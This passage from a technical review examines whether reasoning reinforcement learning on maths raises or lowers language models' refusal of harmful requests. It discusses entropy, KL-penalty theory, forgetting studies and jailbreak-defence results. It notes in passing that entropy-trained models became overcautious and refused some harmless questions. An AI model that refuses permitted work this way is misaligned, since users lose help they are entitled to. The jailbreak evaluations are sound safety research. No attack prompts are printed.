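where p_ref and p_ans are the shares of the two modes, and H_ref and H_ans are the entropies of the wording within each. In the example this is −0.85 + 4.25 − 1.10 = 2.30. Refusal gains because answers vary in wording by more than enough to offset their larger share.

Lowering the sampling temperature instead reduces refusal here. Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses, and refusal starts with a probability of 30%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.09 for refusal and 0.49 for compliance, which leaves refusal with only 16% once they are rescaled to sum to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature is not, in general, equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Sharpening whole responses favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, while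 a low temperature favours tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature reweights next tokens without any information about the answers they lead to.

Whether a minority refusal becomes more or less likely depends on which operation reasoning RL resembles. On maths, it looks more like sharpening whole responses. The checker rewards complete solutions, and Karan and Du found that after GRPO, a model's solutions clustered near the peak of the starting model's own likelihood. Harmful prompts have no such reward, so any change there comes through shared parameters and may not take the same form.

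Length also complicates the wording argument. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so a one-line refusal can easily be more likely than any particular page-long answer. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, show how strong this bias towards short responses can be. They used RL to train models on maths problems, with the log-likelihood of the response under the starting model as the only reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on the MATH-500 benchmark at its best checkpoint, then collapsed to 19.6% by the end of training. When they fixed the response length and left the end-of-response token out of the likelihood, the model ended at 60.0%. They conclude that likely responses tend to be short.

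Pure sharpening of this kind might well increase refusals, but partly by favouring any short reply, even to harmless prompts. On maths, rewarding correct answers removes most of the pressure towards short replies, since a short useless reply earns no reward. With that reward, the same model ended at 66.9%. In reasoning RL, brevity therefore probably helps refusal less than the string arithmetic suggests.

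### Low entropy as the only reward

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the sharpening view. Shen and colleagues sent four instruction-tuned models 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and compared the average entropy per token of refusals and harmful answers. Refusals had lower entropy in every model, by a moderate to large margin of 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. Within the responses, phrases such as "I cannot" had the lowest entropy, and phrases that signal willingness, such as "Sure", had the highest. Shen and colleagues attribute this to safety training, in which a model practises a small set of refusal templates many times.

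They then used low entropy as a reward. For each prompt the model wrote four responses, and each response scored minus its average token entropy. The rest was ordinary GRPO with a small KL penalty. There were no safety labels, human ratings or reward model. Thirty training steps gave these results:

| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful answers | Defence rate before | Defence rate after |
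|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

The defence rate is the share of attacks that a model withstands, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods applied to 100 harmful requests. Shen and colleagues measured it in two ways, by searching for stock refusal phrases and by having other language models grade the responses for harm. The graders also count useless answers as successful defences, so their score is closer to one minus the unsafe rate than to the refusal rate. This method scored higher than the alternatives on both measures.

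The control experiments make the result more convincing. Reversing the reward, so that high entropy scored well, lowered the defence rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 84.3% to 72.1% and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 84.7% to 76.3%. Random rewards left both models within a percentage point of where they started, so RL updates alone don't explain the change. A reward for low perplexity, another measure of confidence, worked almost as well as the low-entropy reward. However, the reversed reward also lowered Llama's MATH-500 score from 49.0% to 45.3% and made its coding worse, so some of the lost safety may come from general damage to the model rather than from higher entropy itself.

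These experiments are weak evidence about transfer from maths, because Shen and colleagues trained on about 15,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that includes harmful requests. On those requests, rewarding low entropy is very nearly the same as rewarding refusal, whereas reasoning RL never rewards refusing them. In a group of one refusal and three harmful answers, if each response has the average Llama-3.1-8B entropy for its type, the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73. A correct maths solution gets the same advantage when a quarter of its group is correct.

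Shen and colleagues did not test whether applying the entropy reward to maths problems alone changes how often a model refuses harmful prompts, but they did see transfer in the other direction. Scores on AMC, a set of maths competition problems, rose and then fell as the model grew more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. Training past 30 steps added little safety and made such refusals more likely. Refusing and answering evidently share enough parameters that training on one kind of prompt affects behaviour on the other.

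### Majority votes as the reward

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing test. They applied label-free RL to five instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. This method rewards agreement with the majority answer, here among 64 responses to each problem. Because it favors the answer the model already produces most often, it is about as close to deliberate sharpening as training gets.

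When the training data contained only maths problems, unsafe rates on three sets of jailbreak prompts moved by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose unsafe rate on one set fell from 35% to 5%.

The sharpening view predicts that unsafe rates should fall where they started below 50% and rise where they started above it. In the 12 comparisons that started below 50%, the rate fell in 7, rose in 2 and stayed the same in 3. In the 3 that started above, it rose in 2 and fell in 1. Rates moved in the predicted direction more often than against it, but most of the changes are no larger than the fluctuations within a single run, so the support is very weak.

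Adding jailbreak prompts to the training data had much larger effects. Unsafe rates on held-out prompts of the same kind fell in 13 of 15 cases. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-0.5B's unsafe rate fell from 74% to zero, which suggests that refusal became the usual response to many prompts where it had been the less likely one. The model's maths accuracy still improved, from 8.0% to 13.3%, so it had not stopped working.

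Khattar and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one in the wording example. Their software takes the last token of each response as its vote. Refusals tend to end alike, so their votes agree, while harmful answers end in many different ways and split the vote. This advantage is not reliable, since Qwen2.5-1.5B's unsafe rate rose from 82% to 94% on the same set of jailbreaks.

Another of their experiments fits the sharpening view less well. They replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary chatbot instructions and trained on those together with the maths problems. Unsafe rates on one jailbreak set then rose for all five models, including from 4% to 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 9% to 22% for Llama-3.2-1B. Every model had started below 30%, so amplifying the majority response should have lowered the rates. The rise seems instead to come from the models learning to comply with more requests,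 which is also how Khattar and colleagues explain it.

These models are small, and a vote on the last token is a strange reward for an open-ended instruction. Still, RL without any harmful prompts made them less safe on requests where they usually gave no harmful help.

### Entropy after training with a safety reward

*Beyond SFT* shows that entropy and safety change together in reasoning models. The study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on safety prompts, using a learned reward model to score the responses. The refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests based on regulations and company policies, rose from 26% to 66%. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME also rose, from 46.3% to 49.5%.

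To see what had changed, the study took passages of the original model's reasoning, ran each trained version over the same text, and recorded the entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model may change course:

| Model | Entropy on harmful prompts (bits) | Entropy on AIME problems (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.12 | 2.73 |
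| After RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

RL cut entropy by more than half on harmful prompts and by only 4% on maths. The paper interprets this as the model exploring fewer unsafe lines of thought while staying free to explore solutions. If so, a model can become more certain about harmful requests without narrowing its reasoning on maths, roughly the reverse of an entropy collapse on maths.

This is weak evidence that low entropy causes refusal. The reward model favoured safe responses, so the drop in entropy may be a by-product of learning to refuse. Every version's entropy was also measured on text written by the original model, so low entropy could mean confidence in continuing that model's reasoning, harmful or not. A more serious problem is that a model can be confident and unsafe. The first row shows that, before safety training, the model was already far more certain on harmful prompts than on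 maths, yet it refused only about a quarter of the requests on AIR-Bench.

### How many prompts are mixed cases

Sharpening can do little on prompts that a model always refuses or always answers, so its effect depends on the prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) counted such prompts by sending 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

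At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. Many of these changes involve partial answers rather than a flip between refusing and complying. Over all 20 samples per prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label, because of small numerical differences between runs and inconsistent judging rather than sampling.

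Larsen's numbers support the premise that refusal is usually the majority mode. The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time. The mixed cases were concentrated in a few topics. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and the models fully complied with 46% of them. Responses to prompts about self-harm were almost perfectly consistent, so sharpening has little left to improve on topics like that.

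Lowering the temperature made decisions more consistent, as expected from the arithmetic. On average, the most common label for a prompt covered 94.2% of its samples at temperature 1.0 and 97.7% at temperature 0. But it did not make the models comply less. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that sampling at a high temperature produces more incoherent text, which helps no one. Lowering the temperature also pushes prompts that the models refuse in only a minority of samples towards compliance, which could offset the gains on other prompts.

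### Why temperature is an imperfect stand-in for training

Reasoning RL changes a model's parameters in response to rewards on maths, and its effect on other prompts depends on how those changes carry over, whereas temperature applies the same operation to every token on every prompt. Counting refusals at a lower temperature therefore may not give a good estimate of the effect of reasoning RL.

Karan and Du's results show that sampling at a low temperature and training with GRPO can have similar effects on maths but opposite effects on tasks outside the training set. On MATH-500, a low temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 69.0%, about two-thirds of the gain from GRPO, which raised it to 78.5%. On the HumanEval coding problems, a low temperature raised the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 21.3% to 58.5%, while GRPO training on maths lowered it to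 13.4%. Harmful requests are also outside the training set, so a low temperature and GRPO may affect refusal differently too.

Unlike temperature, training can also change which token is most likely. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on maths using a template that suppresses its usual reasoning. Within ten steps of GRPO, the average response grew from 585 to 964 tokens, and by step 40 it exceeded 2,000. Much of the early gain came from reviving the model's existing habit of longer working. Moving the weights in a single direction, found from the untrained model's own outputs, raised accuracy by 13.8 points without any reward, although the size of the step had to be taken from a trained model.

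If a few dozen training steps on maths can bring back a habit that the prompt suppresses, training could in principle also change whether a model usually answers or refuses a harmful request. The sharpening calculation cannot represent a change in either direction.

### Where refusal is the minority

The sharpening view is most persuasive for an ordinary chat model facing an obviously harmful request, and much less reassuring for reasoning models. In *Beyond SFT*, Qwen3-8B refused 40% of the AIR-Bench requests with its reasoning mode on, and the DeepSeek model refused 26%.

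The effect of sharpening on such models would depend on how refusals are distributed across prompts. If the DeepSeek model refused every prompt with probability 0.26, squaring would cut that to 0.11. If it always refused 26% of the prompts and always answered the rest, squaring would change nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires sampling each prompt repeatedly, but safety benchmarks usually sample only one response per prompt.

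Base models are probably the worst case. Larsen's models were all instruction-tuned, so their high refusal rates don't carry over to base models. Without safety tuning, refusal is likely to be a minority mode even on plainly harmful prompts, and the model may also lack the stock phrases that could keep that mode from shrinking. In an RL-Zero run, then, sharpening and squeezing should both reduce refusals, so a fall in the refusal rate would not show which was at work. Separating them requires a safety-tuned model and prompts that it already refuses most of the time.

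## The case that reasoning RL leaves refusal unchanged

Training on maths may hardly change how a model handles harmful requests, although the squeezing and sharpening views both assume that it does. The argument for little change rests on a theorem about the policy that training optimises towards, and on experiments that measure how much a model forgets when it learns a new task through RL.

### The policy that training aims for

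Cho and colleagues split the writing of a response into two stages. The model first picks a path r, a general way of responding, from a finite list, and then writes the tokens. They assume that on a given prompt each path has a fixed probability g(r) of passing the checker and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. Training maximises expected success minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any distribution q over paths, that objective equals

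β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p\*), where p\*(r) = p_ref(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Here p_ref is the starting model's distribution and Z is the constant that makes p\* sum to one. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals p\*, so p\* is the only optimum. It is found by multiplying each path's starting probability by a weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescaling.

The average safety of the optimum is the starting model's average of s times w, divided by its average of w. Subtracting the starting safety gives the drift:

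E\*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but they prove an equality, so the formula also gives the direction. Safety falls if the paths that pass the checker more often are also less safe. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change, however much the model improves at the task. When they are not independent, Cho and colleagues prove that the drift is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, where the divergence is the starting model's average of (p\*/p_ref − 1)².

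Entropy does not appear in the drift formula. Under independence, the model's entropy on maths could fall to zero without any change in safety.

### An example with two kinds of response

Suppose someone asks for a program that secretly records another person's keystrokes, and the training software runs tests on whatever code comes back. The model refuses 90% of the time, which is safe but fails the tests. Otherwise it complies, which is unsafe and passes them. With β at 0.5:

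| | Refusing | Complying |
|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Success g | 0 | 1 |
| Weight exp(g/β) | 1 | 7.39 |
| Share × weight | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Share after | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Refusal falls by 35 percentage points, and the covariance formula gives the same figure. The worst-case bound is 1.17, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The bound is informative only when the optimum stays close to the starting model. If a single path with starting probability p ends up with all the probability, the bound is √(1/p − 1), which exceeds 1 whenever p is below one half. Entropy collapse concentrates probability in this way, so the bound becomes weaker as collapse progresses.

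If instead no tests run on this request and every response scores zero, both weights are 1 and the model still refuses 90% of the time. Cho and colleagues have this case in mind when they defend independence, arguing that a well-designed reward is zero outside the targeted tasks.

### Is refusal independent of reward?

On an ordinary maths problem, a correct solution, a wrong solution and a refusal are all harmless. Because safety is constant, it is trivially independent of success, so the theorem correctly implies no drift.

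However, the covariance becomes negative if s stands for refusing instead of being safe, because refusing a solvable problem always scores zero, while answering sometimes scores one. Suppose a model refuses a maths problem with probability 0.001 and answers correctly 60% of the time when it tries. With β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the weight on answering is exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and the optimal refusal probability is about 3 in 10 billion. This theory therefore agrees with the squeezing hypothesis on maths prompts.

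Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen chat model on grade-school maths, with a reward of b for declining with "I don't know" and r for a correct answer. Answering earns more reward on average when p × r exceeds b, where p is the model's accuracy when it answers (0.70 before training). The model did not end up declining most problems in any run above that threshold. Ordinary reasoning RL sets b to zero, so any problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes declines will push it towards answering.

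### Prompts outside the training set

The proof by Cho and colleagues optimises each prompt separately, as if a model could change its replies to one prompt without affecting its replies to others. If a harmful prompt were in the batch and every response to it earned the same reward, only the KL penalty would act on it, and the optimum would be the model's starting behaviour. But the training data contains no harmful requests, so the objective has no reward or penalty for them, and every behaviour on them is equally optimal. The model's behaviour on these requests depends on the parameters they share with maths, which the theorem leaves out.

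Engineers could make the theorem more relevant by adding harmful prompts with a constant reward and keeping the KL penalty on. They would have to exempt those prompts from the usual rule of dropping groups with identical rewards.

Bottman and Oblomkov do model the shared parameters, with a gradient formula much like that of Nguyen and colleagues. Their experiments with code show that carry-over from other prompts can outweigh a prompt's own reward. When the program in front of the model is correct, the model is rewarded only for calling it correct, so it would do so if each prompt were optimised separately. But when the reward for exposing bugs in other programs was three times the break-even level, two models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. At twice the break-even level, they did about as well on correct programs as before RL. Maths problems and harmful requests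 have less in common than these code prompts, so the carry-over between them is presumably much weaker, but it would have to be zero for the theorem to hold exactly.

### Small and missing KL penalties

The penalties used in practice are very small. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion one. At these values, even a slight dependence of reward on refusal can drastically change the optimal refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, and complying is one percentage point more likely to earn reward than refusing. With β at 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of complying by exp(10), or about 22,000, which reduces the refusal rate to 0.04%.

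Real training stops long before it reaches such an optimum. The sensitivity is therefore less alarming, but the theorem is also less useful, because its formula describes a model that nobody deploys. The small average changes in harm that Cho and colleagues measured are equally compatible with independence and with runs that stopped early.

Even a moderate KL penalty does little to stop a model from abandoning a type of response. If a model stops giving a response that it used to give 30% of the time, the divergence on that prompt is −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats. With β at 0.04, the penalty is 0.014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For a response that it gave 99% of the time, the penalty is still only 0.18. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves a related result for RL that penalises errors and lets the model abstain. In that setting, the KL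 penalty permits collapse more readily than the penalty on squared weight changes that some analyses use in its place.

Many recent recipes use no penalty, which makes the weights infinite, so the formula no longer applies. Every policy that always passes the checker is then optimal, including one that can no longer refuse anything. If a model still refuses after such a run, something other than the objective must have preserved that behavior.

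### Learning from the model's own responses

One possible explanation is that GRPO trains on on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model has just produced, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of responses, often from another model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in terms of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence KL(π\* ‖ π), which is large when the model π misses something that the target π\* produces. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ π\*), which is large when the model produces something that the target would not. For RL, the target is the reweighted policy from Cho and colleagues' theorem.

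Reverse KL is known for concentrating on some modes and dropping others, which suggests that RL should forget more. A one-dimensional simulation shows when it does. The target has an old mode centred at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode centred at 3.5, with the other 25%. Forgetting is the loss of overlap between the policy and the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training continues until the overlap with the new mode has risen by 0.9.

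If the policy is a single bell curve that starts on the old mode, it can learn the new mode only by leaving the old one. In this case RL does forget more than fine-tuning, losing 0.70 of the overlap compared with 0.64. Fine-tuning stretches the curve to cover both modes.

A policy with two peaks, one starting near the old mode and the other at 0.5, behaves differently. Fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the overlap at a high learning rate, and at a low rate it failed to learn the new mode. RL moved the second peak to the target and left the first largely intact. Samples from the first peak already fit the target, so they do little to change it, while samples from the second peak pull that peak towards 3.5. Fine-tuning draws its samples only from the new mode, and any probability the policy keeps on the old mode lowers the likelihood of those samples.

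The advantage depends on how far the second peak has to move. The distance was 3 units in that simulation. When Chen, Razin and colleagues raised it to between 4 and 6 units, RL began to forget the old mode too.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems about the two-peak case. When the training data come only from the new mode, the best weight for the old mode under forward KL is exactly zero, even if the model represents that mode perfectly. Under reverse KL, the optimum keeps the old mode at its intended weight. Learning the new mode still pulls on the old one, but the pull shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. That factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8. If refusing requests and solving equations are far apart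 in this sense, learning to solve equations should barely affect refusal.

However, the RL target in both papers includes the old mode. In reasoning RL, the target is the starting policy reweighted by reward, so it keeps a 75–25 split between the old and new modes only if the checker rewards both equally. If the old mode gets a reward of 0 and the new one gets 1, then with β at 0.05, the old mode's target share is about 6 in a billion. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a model will keep refusing maths problems. It is a better analogy for behaviour on other prompts, where the reward doesn't apply, but it has no prompts, so it can't show how much training on one affects another.

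Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also point out that if a model gives some response with probability 0.001, about 60% of batches of 512 samples will contain no example of it. Those batches update the model as if the new behaviour were the only one. Their remedy is to mix some old samples into every batch. In reasoning RL, no batch contains a refusal of a harmful request.

### How much language models forget

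Chen, Razin and colleagues also trained four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a total. They then measured the average change in accuracy on the other tasks, which also included a maths benchmark and two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

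| Model and training task | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss elsewhere, fine-tuning | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

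A negative loss is a small improvement. Countdown is the closest of the three to ordinary reasoning RL, and it gives the best evidence for this view. GRPO raised Llama's Countdown score by 60 points without lowering its average score elsewhere. Llama also kept its ability to hold open-ended conversations. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, it won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and none after fine-tuning on Countdown.

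The paper does not give separate scores for the two safety datasets. The average after Countdown training covers five tasks, including these two, so a 5-point loss on one would lower the average by only 1 point, and a gain on another task could cancel it. The results are strong evidence that GRPO preserves abilities in general, but only weak evidence about refusal.

Without the KL penalty, GRPO showed a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every setting except the Llama models on IFEval, so the penalty doesn't seem to be what protects the models from forgetting. GRPO's way of computing advantages isn't essential for this either. Chen, Razin and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, an older algorithm, without any advantage estimate. Models trained this way usually learned less but also forgot little, although Llama lost 7.7 points after IFEval training.

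Training on fresh samples reduced forgetting the most. Models fine-tuned on correct responses from the starting model forgot a lot, but they forgot little or nothing when the researchers regenerated the responses at the start of each epoch. On this evidence, dropping the KL penalty is less risky than the theorem suggests.

### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) independently found the same contrast. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings and no KL penalty for GRPO. As GRPO improved performance on the new task, scores on six benchmarks of other abilities, none of which tests refusal, stayed nearly flat. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was maths.

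They attribute forgetting to how far the model moves from its starting distribution, measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π) on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this one quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, changes in the weights explained at most 58%. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, it is surprising that a measurement on the new task predicts losses on old ones. If the rule also held for refusal, developers could use maths prompts alone to estimate the risk to refusal.

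Another experiment suggests that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would train a model to solve the image task with the smallest possible divergence. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

They also offer a theorem to explain why RL stays close to where it started. With pass-or-fail rewards and no penalty, under certain conditions policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. For a single prompt with no other constraints, that policy is the starting distribution with the failures removed and the rest rescaled. If the only two correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, they end at 0.67 and 0.33.

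The proof treats each update as a complete projection onto the successful samples, but small gradient steps produce a different result. In the softmax toy model used for the squeezing hypothesis, where a wrong answer starts at probability 0.4, the same two solutions end up at 0.88 and 0.11 when accuracy reaches 99%. Their ratio grows from 2:1 to 8:1, consistent with the feedback Sinha and colleagues describe. RL is therefore probably less conservative on its training prompts than the theorem implies.

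Chen, Razin and colleagues found a looser relation between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. In a straight-line fit, divergence would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in Llama-3.2-1B without lowering its average score on other tasks, while fine-tuning on IFEval produced a divergence of 61.1 and lowered that average by 26.2 points. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing tasks whose responses differ in length, since divergence adds up over tokens. Still, a small divergence on maths is not enough to conclude that refusal is preserved.

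In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on the science questions using only its own correct responses, with no penalty for wrong ones. This preserved its other abilities about as well as GRPO did. Jin and colleagues found that a similar restriction, to non-negative advantages, produced the deepest entropy collapse of their variants. Together, the results suggest that a deep collapse on the training task need not cause broad forgetting, although they come from different models and tasks.

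### Tasks that the model cannot yet do

The distant-target simulation suggests that RL should change a model more when a task requires something new. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, report evidence of this for the readability of a model's reasoning. They prove that grading only final answers puts no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language while reward keeps rising. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because its data come from a fixed distribution. The proof doesn't show that RL training will actually produce the drift.

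They trained three small base models on grade-school maths. Other models then read increasingly long portions of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the final answer. Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems before training, produced reasoning that was harder to follow after RL than after fine-tuning. Qwen's reasoning was about equally easy to follow after either method. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

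These are base models with about a billion parameters, and the evidence concerns how readable their reasoning is, not whether they refuse. But if drift on the training task predicts losses elsewhere, the reassuring results from familiar tasks may not hold for long training runs on problems a model can barely solve.

### Small drift on average

The evidence on forgetting supports a prediction of small average drift, but refusal could still drift more on some prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and refuses the other 20 half of the time, for an overall refusal rate of 90%. If training lowers refusal on those 20 prompts from 50% to 35%, the overall rate falls to 87%. This 3-point drop is slightly smaller than the average loss for Llama-3.1-8B after GRPO on IFEval, yet the model now fails to refuse the 20 affected prompts 30% more often (65% of the time, up from 50%).

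Sharpening could also raise refusal on some prompts and lower it on others, leaving the average refusal rate unchanged. An unchanged average is therefore compatible with all three views.

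## Does entropy fall on unseen prompts, and which entropy matters?

The squeezing and sharpening views both require the narrowing learned on maths to carry over to harmful requests, while the view that refusal stays the same predicts little change there. The first thing to check is therefore whether entropy falls on prompts outside the training set. Some narrowing seems to carry over to these prompts, but no published study appears to measure the entropy of replies to harmful requests before and after reasoning RL. The entropy that researchers usually log is also a poor guide to refusal.

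### Entropy on the prompt's own words

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths alone and tracked its entropy on prompts from AIME and from IF-Eval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. Entropy fell on both sets, more so on AIME, and then levelled off. Adding an entropy bonus to training helped maintain entropy.

These figures describe the tokens of the prompt, not the response. At each position in a prompt, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, even though the user has already written it. Low prompt entropy means that the model predicts the user's wording confidently. A model could be nearly certain how a request for bomb-making instructions will end and still have a substantial chance of either refusing or complying.

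The result is still informative about transfer, because GRPO's objective covers only response tokens and so doesn't directly reward certainty about prompts. The drop in prompt entropy is a side effect of changes to shared parameters, and it extends to instructions unrelated to maths. But Jin and colleagues tested no harmful prompts, and prompt entropy was barely related to accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 on three maths benchmarks.

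The IF-Eval scores are a better hint about responses. After training, the model satisfied an instruction in 30.2% of attempts, up from 22.7%, but the share of instructions it satisfied at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. When Jin and colleagues trained on a cluster of 616 similar problems, which lowered training entropy much further, the average was about the same at 30.7%, but the share satisfied at least once was only 67.8%. Successes had become concentrated on fewer instructions, as we would expect if the model had settled into one way of handling each. But both measures rose on coding problems, so maths training does not have this effect on every unseen task.

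### Replies to chat prompts

Maths training can greatly change how a model replies to ordinary requests. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition problems with a rule-based checker, no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended requests, it rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 maths solutions left both scores almost unchanged, so exposure to maths text doesn't explain the gain.

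This supports the transfer premise in a general form, since reasoning RL clearly affects replies to prompts unlike those in training. But a win rate measures quality, and it can rise whether replies become more or less varied. Qwen3-4B-Base is also a base model, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer a request instead of continuing the text, a skill chat models already have.

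The closest evidence on variety comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning by the distance between their sentence embeddings. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average across 15 tasks, with at least 71% on every task and about 100% on creative writing. In the Think lineage, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the variety. If reasoning RL caused a general collapse on unseen prompts, the RL-Zero models should have shown it.

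That is decent evidence against a general collapse of meaning, although some of the RL-Zero models trained on rewards for instruction following or general tasks rather than maths. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because these models started without safety tuning and embedding distance can miss important differences. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the final Think model had lost 78% of the base model's variety by this measure. Yet its responses to the same prompt still contradicted one another on balance, according to a classifier trained to detect contradictions. The responses had become alike in phrasing but either took opposite positions or were incoherent, and the classifier can't distinguish between the two.

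### Three entropies

It helps to separate three quantities that papers often call by the same name:

- Token entropy is policy entropy, the per-token average that training software usually logs.
- Answer entropy is the uncertainty about the final answer, after grouping together all responses that reach the same answer.
- Mode entropy is the uncertainty about the kind of response, such as refusing or answering.

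Suppose every response Y belongs to exactly one mode M. We can expand their joint entropy in two ways:

H(Y, M) = H(Y) + H(M given Y) = H(M) + H(Y given M)

Once we have read the response, its mode is no longer uncertain, so H(M given Y) is zero. That leaves the chain rule:

H(response) = H(mode) + H(response given mode)

With two modes, H(mode) is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, when both are equally likely. A third mode for useless replies would raise the maximum to only 1.10 nats. The total on the left is far larger because a response's entropy is the expected sum of its token entropies. At 0.118 nats per token, the final training entropy in Jin and colleagues' main run, a 1,000-token response has about 118 nats of entropy. The choice between refusing and answering accounts for at most 0.6% of that.

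The next table shows how this affects an entropy curve. It starts from 0.366 nats per token, the same model's entropy before training. For simplicity, it assumes that every response has 1,000 tokens and that wording is equally varied in both modes. The figures come from maths, and the harmful prompt is hypothetical.

| | Refusal share | H(mode) | H(response given mode) | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
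| Before training | 50% | 0.69 | 365.3 | 0.366 |
| Only the wording narrows | 50% | 0.69 | 117.3 | 0.118 |
| Only the split moves | 1% | 0.06 | 365.3 | 0.365 |

In the second row, entropy falls by two-thirds and the model refuses as often as before. In the third, refusals nearly disappear, but the entropy curve moves by less than 0.001, too little to notice on a training plot.

### When token and answer entropy move apart

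Real models show the same kind of separation on maths. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from several models before and after reasoning RL, and computed both token entropy and answer entropy:

| Model | Token entropy before | Token entropy after | Answer entropy before | Answer entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.66 |
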